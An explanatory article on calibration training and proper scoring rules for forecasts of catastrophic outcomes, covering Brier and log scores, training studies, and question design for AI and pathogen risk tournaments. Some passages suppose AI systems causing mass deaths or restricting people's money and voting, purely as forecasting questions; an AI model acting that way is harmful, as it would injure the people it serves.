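# Calibration Training and Proper Scoring for Forecasts of Catastrophic Technology Outcomes

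## What calibration and scoring are, and why catastrophes strain them

Calibration training is instruction and practice meant to bring a person's stated probabilities into line with how often that person is right. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number used to compare forecasters. Some scoring rules are "proper", which roughly means that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. Meteorologists developed early versions for rain forecasts, and psychologists, economists and the organisers of forecasting tournaments later adopted them.

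Researchers now ask for probabilities of catastrophes too, such as an AI system or an engineered pathogen killing a large part of humanity. The answers range from far below 1% to well above 10%, a difference large enough to change what a government should do. It therefore matters whether training and scoring can get honest, useful probabilities from people with opposing views, and whether anyone can tell whose are better.

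### Beliefs as numbers

Philosophers disagree about what a probability is. The lecture *Three Paths to Subjective Probability* (Mayo-Wilson, 2013) contrasts the view that it is a relative frequency with the view that it measures the strength of an individual's belief, which is called subjective probability. Forecasts of single events need the second interpretation. An analyst who puts 30% on a ceasefire by June means, roughly, that she would as soon bet on the ceasefire as on drawing a red ball from an urn with 30 red balls in 100. She cannot mean that ceasefires come in 30% of Junes like this one, since there is only one.

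A forecast can be checked only if people agree beforehand on what would make it come true. Forecasting questions therefore come with resolution criteria, a written statement of the event, the deadline and the evidence that will count. "Will AI cause a disaster?" is too vague for opponents to agree on an answer. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants, defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, as the institute's research director explains in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. A judge applies the criteria and resolves the question when the event happens or the deadline passes, whichever comes first.

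### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose Ruth, Tom and Ines forecast the same twenty events, all to be settled within a month. Seven of the events happen. The table groups the events by the forecast each person gave.

| Number of events | How many happened | Ruth | Tom | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 35% | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 40% | 35% | 40% |
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 35% | 100% |

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose one in ten of the events Ruth gave a 10% chance happened, and four in five of those she gave an 80% chance. Ruth is then perfectly calibrated. Tom is too if he gave every event a 35% chance and 35% of them happened, but his forecasts are no more useful for planning than the overall rate.

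Tom lacks discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Ines discriminates as well as Ruth, since she sorted the events into the same three groups. But she is overconfident, because one event she put at 0% happened and one she put at 100% did not. She could correct this by learning to say 10% instead of 0%, and 80% instead of 100%. To improve his discrimination, Tom would have to learn something about the events themselves, so calibration training would help Ines much more than Tom.

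Real forecasters show the same mixture. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, tabulated 85 rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Rain followed 7% of the forecasts below 20%, but only half of those at 80% or above. The forecaster could tell wet periods from dry ones, and Brier advised adjusting the probability scale.

Twenty forecasts are too few to show whether someone is well calibrated, though. If each of the ten events in the top row had a true chance of 10%, the probability that none of them would happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If none did, Ines's forecasts of 0% would have looked perfect and Ruth's forecasts of 10% slightly too high.

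### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

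Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. If it rains, the Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the log score is −ln 0.7 = 0.36. If it stays dry, the Brier score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 and the log score is −ln 0.3 = 1.20, because the forecast implied a 30% chance of dry weather. A 50% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69 whether or not it rained.

Averaged over the twenty events, Ruth's Brier score is 0.145, Ines's 0.160 and Tom's 0.228. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to take such an average apart. In the form that *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives, with slightly different symbols:

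Brier score = (1/n) Σ nₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − (1/n) Σ nₖ(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f)

Here n is the number of forecasts, nₖ the number in group k, pₖ the probability stated for that group, fₖ the share of the group's events that happened, and f the share that happened overall. The first term measures miscalibration, which always worsens the score. The second term measures discrimination, which improves the score. The last term depends only on the events, so it is the same for every forecaster who answers the same questions. In this example it is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275.

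Tom's other two terms are both zero, so his score is the last term, 0.2275. Ruth has no miscalibration and 0.0825 of discrimination, so her score is 0.2275 − 0.0825 = 0.145. Ines has the same discrimination as Ruth, but her overconfidence adds 0.015 to her score. A useful forecaster should score below the last term, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out, which means having more discrimination than miscalibration. Tom doesn't, because he has no discrimination, even though he is perfectly calibrated.

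The log score ranks Ines last, although the Brier score puts her comfortably ahead of Tom. Ruth averages 0.456 and Tom 0.647, but Ines's average is infinite because she gave probability zero to an event that happened. Asking more questions would not necessarily resolve this conflict. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so whoever picks the rule also decides which errors matter most.

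### What makes a rule proper

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The expected score is calculated from the forecaster's own beliefs, so the definition holds even if those beliefs are wrong.

Some natural-looking scoring rules give forecasters a better expected score for misreporting their beliefs. One is absolute loss, the distance between forecast and outcome, which the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) list beside the Brier and log scores. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 20% chance. If she says 20%, her penalty is 0.8 when the event happens and 0.2 when it does not, so her expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If she says 0%, it is only 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. She therefore does better by calling the event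 impossible, even though she thinks it has one chance in five. Under the Brier score, her expected penalty is 0.16 if she says 20%, 0.20 if she says 0% and 0.25 if she says 50%. The honest report has the lowest expected penalty of the three, and a short proof extends the result to every other report. The log score is also strictly proper.

Brier was concerned about this kind of manipulation. Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts, and he complained that arbitrary grading systems led them into "hedging" or "playing the system", since it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather. He proposed that they state probabilities and be scored on the squared errors. He thought a forecaster who wrote down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself". In his example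 of ten forecasts, three followed by rain, the forecaster scored 0.19, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice those of the single-number version above.)

The log score came from statistics at about the same time. Good (1952) proposed it in *Rational Decisions*, which began as a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. He meant it to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates, and he linked it to information theory. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy, the computer scientist who designed Lisp, first clearly stated propriety as a general property in 1956.

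### Two experts, and two uses of a score

Suppose two experts estimate the probability that a technology will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Expert A says 0.1% and Expert B says 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a similar gap between two groups, which gave 0.12% and 20% on a related question about AI. The experts' possible scores are easy to calculate.

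| Outcome by 2100 | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | A's log score | B's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.000001 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.22 |
| Catastrophe | 0.998 | 0.64 | 6.91 | 1.61 |

An organiser might use such scores to elicit forecasts or to evaluate forecasters. Eliciting means promising a reward in advance so that A and B think hard and report what they believe. Evaluating means ranking A and B afterwards so that people know whom to trust next time. Organisers often use the same formula for both purposes, but success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

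Even a proper scoring rule can fail to elicit honest forecasts if it is used to pick winners. Proper rules encourage honesty when each forecaster's reward is tied directly to their own score, but most tournaments give a prize or a title to the top few. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical tournament, named its top 2% "superforecasters" for their accuracy on short-term questions. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) show how a single prize affects two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. She exaggerates because reporting more than 90% would let her win whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

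This problem arises in practice. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results told interviewers that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that no contest that picks its winner without using chance can make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy in every case. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning.

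A scoring rule can succeed at eliciting honest forecasts and still fail at evaluating them. Suppose Experts A and B each hold a contract that pays according to their Brier score in 2101, and each trusts the contract and cares about the money. Both do best by reporting honestly. If the century passes without a catastrophe, A scores better than B by a factor of 40,000. Yet that outcome had an 80% chance even if B's 20% was exactly right. An observer who began with even odds on which expert had the right probability should move only to about 56% in favour of A, because A gave that outcome 99.9% and B gave it 80%, a ratio of just 1.25. The scores differ so much because the Brier score squares A's very small forecast, and the gap is almost no evidence about who understood the risk.

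### What ordinary forecasting is spared

Forecasts of catastrophe face four difficulties that are not serious for forecasts of rain. Catastrophes are rare, there is only one history rather than many trials, the answer comes late or never, and the catastrophe may leave no one to score the forecast.

Rarity alone makes calibration slow to check. If a forecaster gives 0.1% to each of 1,000 unrelated events and all those probabilities are correct, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens. At a hundred questions a year, that record would take ten years to build. Rarity also makes it harder to obtain a meaningful probability. Most people have little practice in telling 0.1% from 0.5%, and Karger concedes in his interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

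We could see Ruth's calibration only because she had forecast many events. Expert B has made one forecast about one century, and nobody can rerun the century to see whether the catastrophe happens a fifth of the time. Adding more catastrophe questions helps less than their number suggests, because the events are correlated. A war between great powers could raise the danger from pathogens, nuclear weapons and AI at once, so fifty questions might provide only about as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

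Forecasts of catastrophe can also take decades to resolve. A weather forecaster learns the answer the next day and can adjust, but A and B will probably both be dead by 2100. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) observe in *Reciprocal Scoring* that this delay makes it hard to evaluate or reward accuracy. It also makes the forecasts less useful. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that it may be too late to act by the time the most policy-relevant questions are resolved, while the questions that can be resolved soon are of debatable relevance to the long-run risk. Some questions will never be answered. If B's 20% forecast leads governments to adopt strict controls and no catastrophe follows, nobody will observe what would have happened without the controls.

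The last difficulty, which weather forecasters don't face, is that the outcome may leave no one able or willing to pay the forecaster. If a tenth of humanity died, billions of people would still be alive, but there might be no institute with the records and no one interested in paying out on a contract from the 2020s. After an extinction there would be nobody. B scores better than A only if the catastrophe happens (the bottom row of the table), and B can see in advance that a payout is least likely then.

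## Training people to give calibrated probabilities

Calibration training is meant for people who can rank events by likelihood but give inaccurate probabilities, such as 0% when they should say 10%. A trainer asks them many questions with known answers, then shows them how often they were right at each level of confidence. In an afternoon, they get feedback that a forecaster of wars or pandemics might wait years for.

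### A training session, step by step

Hubbard Decision Research sells a typical calibration course, which takes three to four hours online. Kelly and Mandel describe its six modules in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024).

The trainee begins with 20 general knowledge questions. Ten are statements, such as "Mars is farther away from Earth than Venus", which she marks true or false with her confidence, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. The other ten ask for a number, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, and she gives an interval that she is 90% sure contains the answer.

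Suppose a trainee, Nadia, averages 85% confidence on the statements and gets seven out of ten right, while six of her ten 90% intervals contain the right number. She is overconfident by 15 percentage points on the statements and by 30 on the intervals. Ten questions are a small sample, but bad luck is a poor explanation for the interval result. If each interval had a 90% chance of containing the answer, six or fewer would do so only about 1.3% of the time. Eight out of ten would have been much weaker evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated person gets eight or fewer in about 26% of such tests.

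Nadia can estimate how much wider her intervals should be. If her errors follow a bell curve around her best guess, an interval that contains 60% of answers extends 0.84 standard deviations to each side, and one that contains 90% extends 1.64. So she needs intervals about twice as wide. If she had placed Shakespeare's birth between 1570 and 1600, doubling the width would give 1555 to 1615, which includes the true year, 1564.

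The course teaches two techniques for making such corrections without a calculator. In the "equivalent bet" test, Nadia imagines choosing between a bet that pays $1,000 if her interval contains the answer and a wheel that pays $1,000 on 90% of spins. If she prefers the wheel, she is less than 90% sure of her interval and should widen it until she no longer cares which bet she takes. In a "premortem", she assumes that her answer is wrong, thinks of reasons why, and adjusts it. The course also advises trainees to start with extremely wide intervals and narrow them, because most people who start with a best guess don't widen it enough.

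Nadia then takes five more tests and sees her results after each. The last four have 20 questions of each kind. According to the course, calibrated people's intervals usually contain 17 to 19 of the 20 answers, and anyone whose intervals contain fewer than 14 is probably still overconfident.

Quizzes like these teach people to state how sure they are. Courses for forecasters of real events also teach ways to arrive at a probability. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the training that the Good Judgment Project gave its volunteers. One lesson was to begin with a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in comparable cases. The paper's example is the American claim, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Eight of 194 countries, or about 4%, had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them. Adding chemical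 and biological weapons raises the figure to about 13%, and looking only at the Middle East raises it to about 17%, so the choice of comparison can change the starting point by a factor of four. Analysts also had evidence specific to Iraq, so a base rate could not settle the question, but they should have hesitated to sound certain given any of these figures.

Another lesson was to average independent estimates. If one analyst says 30% and another says 50%, a forecast of 40% gets a Brier score 0.01 better than the average of their two scores, whether or not the event happens.

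### What feedback teaches

In the classic experiment, reported in *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 general knowledge questions, each with two possible answers. After every session, each trainee received a graph of their calibration and discussed it with an experimenter for five to ten minutes. Calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions found the same pattern.

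Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggest why people might learn this so quickly. People tend to be right more often when they feel more confident, so they already have some sense of which answers are reliable. They may have trouble turning that feeling into a number. Someone who says 95% whenever she feels fairly sure may only need to learn that she is right 75% of the time in those cases.

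If this is correct, feedback on calibration should help people like Ines but not people like Tom, who lacked discrimination. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal (1992) gave people different kinds of feedback over four sessions, each with 55 forecasts of football games. Feedback on calibration made people less overconfident but did not improve their discrimination. Feedback on discrimination did not improve their forecasts.

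Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared the two kinds of learning in one experiment. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods, such as Renaissance rather than Medieval. Every student judged 100 slides before training and 100 afterwards, half easy and half hard. In between, 29 students saw graphs of their own calibration and received a few minutes of personal advice, 30 attended a half-hour lesson on art history, and 25 did an unrelated task.

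The table gives the averages for the hard slides. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers.

| Hard slides, before → after | Calibration feedback | Art history lesson | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence (percentage points) | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
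| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Both kinds of training improved the Brier score, but for different reasons. The students who saw their calibration graphs became less overconfident but learned nothing measurable about art. Those who took the lesson got 71% of the hard slides right instead of 57%, but remained just as overconfident about them. On the easy slides their overconfidence grew from 4 points to 11, because their confidence rose more than their accuracy.

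This last result should worry anyone who asks domain experts about catastrophes. A virologist or an AI researcher has had years of the equivalent of the art history lesson, and may never have seen a graph of her own calibration. Her knowledge may well improve her forecasts, but it can also make her more confident than it warrants.

The other group improved by giving fewer extreme answers. Untrained students often answered 0% or 100%, and those answers were the worst calibrated. The trainer particularly advised students against such answers where they weren't justified, and after training they rarely gave them. Most of their answers then fell between 30% and 70%, which helped on the hard slides but left them about 2 points underconfident on the easy ones.

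### Better judgment or just more caution

People can look better calibrated simply because they have become less sure of everything. Kelly and Mandel found signs of this among 70 Canadian intelligence analysts who took the Hubbard course. Usually about a week before the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions and gave 20 intervals for city populations. They answered a matched set a few days after the course.

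Before the course, participants gave 90% intervals that were much too narrow, but they were underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Afterwards, the intervals were much better and the underconfidence was worse. The average bias across both tasks fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in this average, so a value near zero doesn't show good calibration. For example, someone who is 20 points overconfident on one task and 20 points underconfident on the other has an average bias of zero.

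How much the analysts improved on one task was almost uncorrelated with how much they improved on the other (−0.06). If they had become better at judging their own certainty, they should have improved on both, and those who improved most on one should have tended to improve most on the other. The study had no control group, so practice may explain some of the changes. But underconfidence on the true-or-false questions grew even though accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, so confidence must have dropped by more than 4 points. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence. They point out that its examples focus on overconfidence, and that in a premortem people consider only why they might be wrong.

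Training that lowers confidence could make intelligence analysts' calibration worse. Kelly and Mandel cite an earlier analysis of more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts, which found that analysts were underconfident in their actual work. Before training its experts, an organisation should therefore test them on questions like the ones they face in their jobs to find out whether they are overconfident or underconfident.

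### Training tested on real forecasts

The best evidence that training helps people forecast real events comes from the Good Judgment Project. Chang and colleagues report four annual tournaments between 2011 and 2015, each with 100 to 150 questions on politics and economics, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. The organisers randomly assigned volunteers to receive either no training or training that took at most an hour. In the first year, the training came in two versions, one on probability and one on building scenarios, which worked about equally well.

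| Year | Untrained forecasters | Trained forecasters | Untrained Brier score | Trained Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 232 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10–11% |
| 2 | 194 | 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116 | 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

(These scores are on Brier's original, doubled scale.)

A gain of 6% to 12% is large for an hour of training, and it appeared every year on new questions. But Chang and colleagues counted only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so the comparison is fair only if similar kinds of people dropped out of both groups. It is also hard to tell which lessons worked. In the fourth year, trained forecasters labelled their explanations with the principles they had used, and those who cited a comparison class had the best scores. However, they chose their own questions and labels, and questions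 with an obvious base rate may be easier.

Some of the benefit seems to have come from extra effort. In the first year, trained forecasters made 1.58 forecasts per question and untrained ones made 1.35, and people who revised more often were more accurate. The timing of forecasts therefore matters, and Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Individual foresight* that the tournament's scoring handled it badly. The usual score averaged a forecaster's daily errors from the day of her first forecast, so she could get a better score by waiting until the news made the answer clearer.

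Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event happens. Omar forecasts 60% for the first 80 days and 90% for the last 20. Lena makes no forecast for the first 80 days, then forecasts 90% for the last 20. Averaging the squared errors over the days each person forecast gives Omar 0.13 and Lena 0.01, although he was as accurate as she was at the end and had put the probability above 50% from the start. Schuler and colleagues treat each day without a forecast as a 50% forecast and give later days more weight, because forecasting usually gets easier as information arrives. In the version they recommend, the first day has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on. This gives Omar a score of 0.11 and Lena 0.16.

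Schuler and colleagues rescored four years of Good Judgment Project data, covering 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions. Training still showed a small benefit on the ordinary Brier score, but none on the scores that took account of timing. They suggest that people forecast later because training takes up time. That seems a weak explanation, since the training lasted under an hour and the average question stayed open for 112 days. Another possibility is that a score which penalises days without a forecast depends heavily on how often people log in, and those differences hide a modest gain in judgment. They also used a strict statistical threshold because they were testing 29 variables at once, so they could have missed a small effect.

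The reanalysis weakens the case for training tournament forecasters, whose employers want accurate probabilities early and kept up to date. It matters less for a survey in which every expert answers questions about 2100 in the same month, because nobody can gain by waiting. The improvement that Chang and colleagues found may be the better guide for such a survey, although it came from questions that typically closed within months.

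### From quizzes to one chance in a thousand

Calibration training relies on quick feedback and mid-range probabilities. Stone and Opel's students circled probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, so they could not choose a value between 0% and 10%. The analysts in Kelly and Mandel's study used a slider with one-point steps, so they could not choose a value between 99% and 100%. Neither experiment could show whether training helps people distinguish 0.1% from 0.5%. The average Brier scores that Chang and colleagues report are not much help either, because forecasting 1% for events that happen 0.1% of the time worsens the expected score by less than 0.0002, even on their scale, which doubles the standard score.

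Suppose Expert A gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance and wants to support the claim that events she rates at 0.1% happen no more often than that. The simplest evidence would be a long list of independent, resolved forecasts in which she had given events a 0.1% chance and none of them had happened. If each event had a 0.1% chance, the probability that none of n events would happen is 0.999ⁿ. For 3,000 events this is about 5%, a common threshold for ruling out luck. If the events were more likely than 0.1%, the probability that none would happen would be even lower, so a list of 3,000 such forecasts would be reasonable evidence for her claim.

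The same calculation gives the length of record needed for other probabilities.

| Stated probability | Independent questions needed, with no occurrence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If A is exactly right and her events happen once in a thousand times, she should expect about three occurrences in 3,000 questions and has only a 5% chance of seeing none. She would probably pass the test only if her 0.1% were too high. If the true chance were 0.01%, for example, she would have a 74% chance of seeing no occurrences. If one event did happen, she would need about 4,700 questions to support the same claim.

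At a hundred questions a year, A would need 30 years to build such a record, even if she could find that many unrelated questions. The record would support only the claim that her 0.1% forecasts are not too low. It could not show that she can tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.001% risk, since both would usually produce long stretches without an event.

Quizzes could supply enough questions much faster. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees answered 200 questions per session, so 3,000 would take 15 sessions. A trainer could write statements of which only one in a thousand was true. Careless mistakes would be a problem, because a trainee who misread one question in 500 would make more errors from misreading than from misjudging the odds. Still, a patient trainee could practise on very small probabilities and find out how she did. She would then have to show that her skill at the quiz carries over to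 forecasts of catastrophe.

### Does the skill carry over to a specialist's own field?

The evidence is mixed on whether calibration training transfers, even between fairly similar tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that their training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. The analysts' improvement on interval questions was unrelated to their improvement on true-or-false questions, although both sets were about city populations.

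Other studies have had more encouraging results. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, trained business students for under 30 minutes. Over 11 weeks, 153 students made 52 forecasts about American college football. The more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this suggests that generic training can carry over to another subject, but they describe it as only a proof of concept. The Good Judgment Project provides stronger evidence, since an hour of general instruction improved forecasts on many political and economic subjects. However, its participants were volunteers with varied backgrounds, so the results don't show how training affects specialists forecasting in their own field.

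Kelly and Mandel list a 2023 study by Doussau and colleagues, on specialists' predictions of cancer trial results, among the exceptions to the general finding that feedback improves calibration. Specialists known for good calibration include weather forecasters and experienced bridge players, who get timely feedback on the things they predict. They can practise on those predictions directly, so they don't need skill to transfer from quizzes on unrelated subjects such as city populations.

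Nobody can practise on catastrophes in this way. A pathogen specialist could practise by forecasting outbreaks or laboratory results, which are closer to the subject than general knowledge. But she would still be moving from events that happen fairly often to one that has never happened, and none of the training experiments tested whether calibration carries over to such an event. How far short-term forecasting records can guide long-term judgment is a separate problem.

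### Whether training brings opponents closer together

Suppose Experts A and B, who forecast 0.1% and 20%, both take the course. Their forecasts could move closer together if the experts differ mainly in how they use numbers. On the account Koriat and colleagues suggest, A might say 0.1% about anything that feels remote, while B says 20% about anything that worries him. If they felt about equally worried, learning how often the events they gave each probability had happened in the past could remove much of the gap.

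If they disagree about the technology itself, there is less reason to expect agreement. Calibration feedback did not help Stone and Opel's students identify a Renaissance painting, and A and B would not learn from it how dangerous an engineered pathogen is, but it might still change their forecasts. One simple way to correct overconfidence is to shrink a forecaster's log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If training led both experts to shrink their log-odds by 30%, A's forecast would rise from 0.1% to about 0.8%, and B's from 20% to about 27%. B's forecast would then be 35 times A's instead of 200 times, but the gap would have grown from about 20 percentage points to about 27.

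This correction would be right only if both experts were overconfident about rare events to the same degree, and a quiz at middling probabilities can't show that. Avoiding extreme answers could be quite wrong for A. Many things do have a chance of one in a thousand or less, and a forecaster who has learned to distrust such numbers will overestimate them.

Teaching base rates could even widen the experts' disagreement. A might compare the coming decades with the whole history of new technologies, in which no invention has killed a tenth of humanity within five years. B might choose the much smaller set of cases where one group gained an overwhelming advantage over another, and note how many of them ended badly. Both would be following the instructions. In the Iraq example, the choice of comparison changed the base rate from 4% to 17%, even though the countries in each comparison could be counted.

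Stone and Opel, Kelly and Mandel, and Chang and colleagues all compared people's answers with the truth, but did not test whether trained people agreed more with each other. Closer agreement would also be hard to interpret. If two of Stone and Opel's students had said 0% and 100% about the same painting, advice to avoid extremes might have moved them to 30% and 70% without either of them learning anything about the painting. A and B could both pass the course's final test and mean the same thing by 80% when talking about city populations, yet still give 0.1% and 20% for a catastrophe by 2100.

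## Writing the questions and asking for very small probabilities

Part of the gap between Expert A's 0.1% and Expert B's 20% may come from how they were asked. If the question was "Will AI cause a catastrophe?", A might picture the end of humanity and B a cyberattack that kills thousands. They would then give different numbers even if they agreed about everything AI might do. The answer format also matters, because people who fill in "1 in ___" can give far smaller numbers than people who fill in "___%".

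### Turning a worry into a question

A question about a catastrophe needs to specify how many deaths would count as one. The XPT's threshold of 10% of the world's population is now more than 800 million deaths. The choice of threshold greatly affects the answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster gave a 9% probability to a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 but only 1% to human extinction.

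"Will AI kill at least 10% of humanity?" is better, but it puts no limit on how long the killing takes. If AI made roads or hospitals slightly more dangerous, the deaths could reach 800 million after several centuries, and few people would call that a catastrophe. The XPT's five-year limit excludes deaths that accumulate this slowly.

Causation is harder to define. For its extinction question, the XPT attributed deaths to AI if AI was their direct or proximate cause. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conditional Trees* that this covered events that would have been extremely unlikely if AI had not been substantially involved in the year before.

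Deaths in a nuclear war that began because an AI system misread a radar signal would count. So would deaths from a virus that a terrorist group made with a chatbot's help, if the group would almost certainly have failed without the chatbot. But if the group kept the virus in a freezer for three years before releasing it, the deaths would probably not count, because AI's involvement ended too early. A forecaster who worries mainly about such delayed attacks should give a lower probability than she would if the question covered everything she fears from AI.

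The question also needs a deadline and a judge. A full version, modelled on the XPT's definitions, might read:

> Will at least 10% of the world's population die within a period of five years or less that ends by 31 December 2100, with AI as the direct or proximate cause? AI counts as the cause if the event would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without AI's substantial involvement in the year before it. A panel of five specialists appointed by the organiser will decide by majority vote, using the United Nations' population estimates or, if those are unavailable, the best national records.

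Under this wording, the question resolves as "no" if a disaster starts in 2099 but doesn't pass the threshold until 2101. The panel still has to judge what would have happened without AI, and its members may disagree. Writing "less than a 1% chance" instead of "extremely unlikely" would make the standard clearer, but nobody could measure that chance either.

The XPT's extinction question was whether the human population would fall below 5,000, so a judge would not have to establish that the last person had died. Some of the tournament's questions also needed a definition of "human". Bridget Williams describes the one used for forecasts of when humanity would end. It covered biological creatures that descended from the humans of 2022 through live births, that could have fertile offspring with those humans, or that at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors would classify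 as *Homo*. Without such a rule, one forecaster might count people who had copied their minds onto computers as survivors, while another counted them as extinct.

McCaslin and colleagues' question writers drafted several versions of each question and looked for ways it could resolve as "yes" without the development they cared about, or as "no" despite it. They turned one expert's worry about AI systems restricting people's lives into a list of thresholds, such as preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. A question about a dangerous type of AI system used the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's definition, so they made him the judge and added a panel of experts in case he was unavailable.

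Even well-written questions sometimes fail. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions. They had AI agents write questions and other agents check them for ambiguity, and they estimate that about 4% of the resulting questions needed annulling. In a sample of 100 that a human expert checked, three had to be annulled because the named source had no usable data, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. The AI-written questions ran for about three months at most, whereas a question about 2100 depends on its source for some 75 years, so the clause about national records is worth including.

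### Asking what would change a forecast

In a conditional question, forecasters estimate how likely one event is if another happens. For example, if AI systems accidentally kill a million people by 2050, how likely is AI to cause extinction by 2100? The answer shows whether a forecaster would treat those deaths as a warning, and researchers can check by 2050 whether the deaths occurred.

Conditional answers also help to catch small probabilities that people chose carelessly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to a catastrophe and a 5% chance to some warning event. She can't consistently put the chance of a catastrophe after that event above 2%, because 5% of 2% is 0.1%. If she says 10%, the chance of the warning event followed by a catastrophe is 0.5%, five times her total for a catastrophe. McCaslin and colleagues' survey software checked for this contradiction and asked people to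 revise their answers.

Scoring is less helpful for conditional forecasts that assume an unlikely event. In a pair of conditional questions, one assumes that an event happens and the other that it doesn't. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* explains that the site scores only the forecast whose assumption came true. If a warning event has a 0.5% chance of happening, a forecast that assumes it happens goes unscored 199 times out of 200.

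A conditional tree links several conditional questions in order of date. To build these trees, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, most of them specialists in AI risk, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first estimated the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that could happen by an early date, often 2030, that the person thought at least 10% likely and that would raise the estimate a lot. The person chose the best event and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. They then repeated the exercise for later dates. The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters answered them all quickly, then spent about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist.

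The shortlist depended partly on each question's "value of information", a measure of how much a forecaster expects to learn about the final outcome from finding out whether an earlier event happened. If U is the final outcome and c is the earlier event, then

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

where KL(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much worse someone's expected log score is if she reports p when she should report q. The formula averages this over the two possible answers, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is.

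For example, one superforecaster gave extinction from AI a 0.1% chance, the same figure that A gives a catastrophe. The earlier event was that AI systems would restrict large numbers of people by 2030, for instance by cutting off their money or stopping them from voting. The superforecaster gave this only a 0.5% chance but put the chance of extinction at 10% if that event happened.

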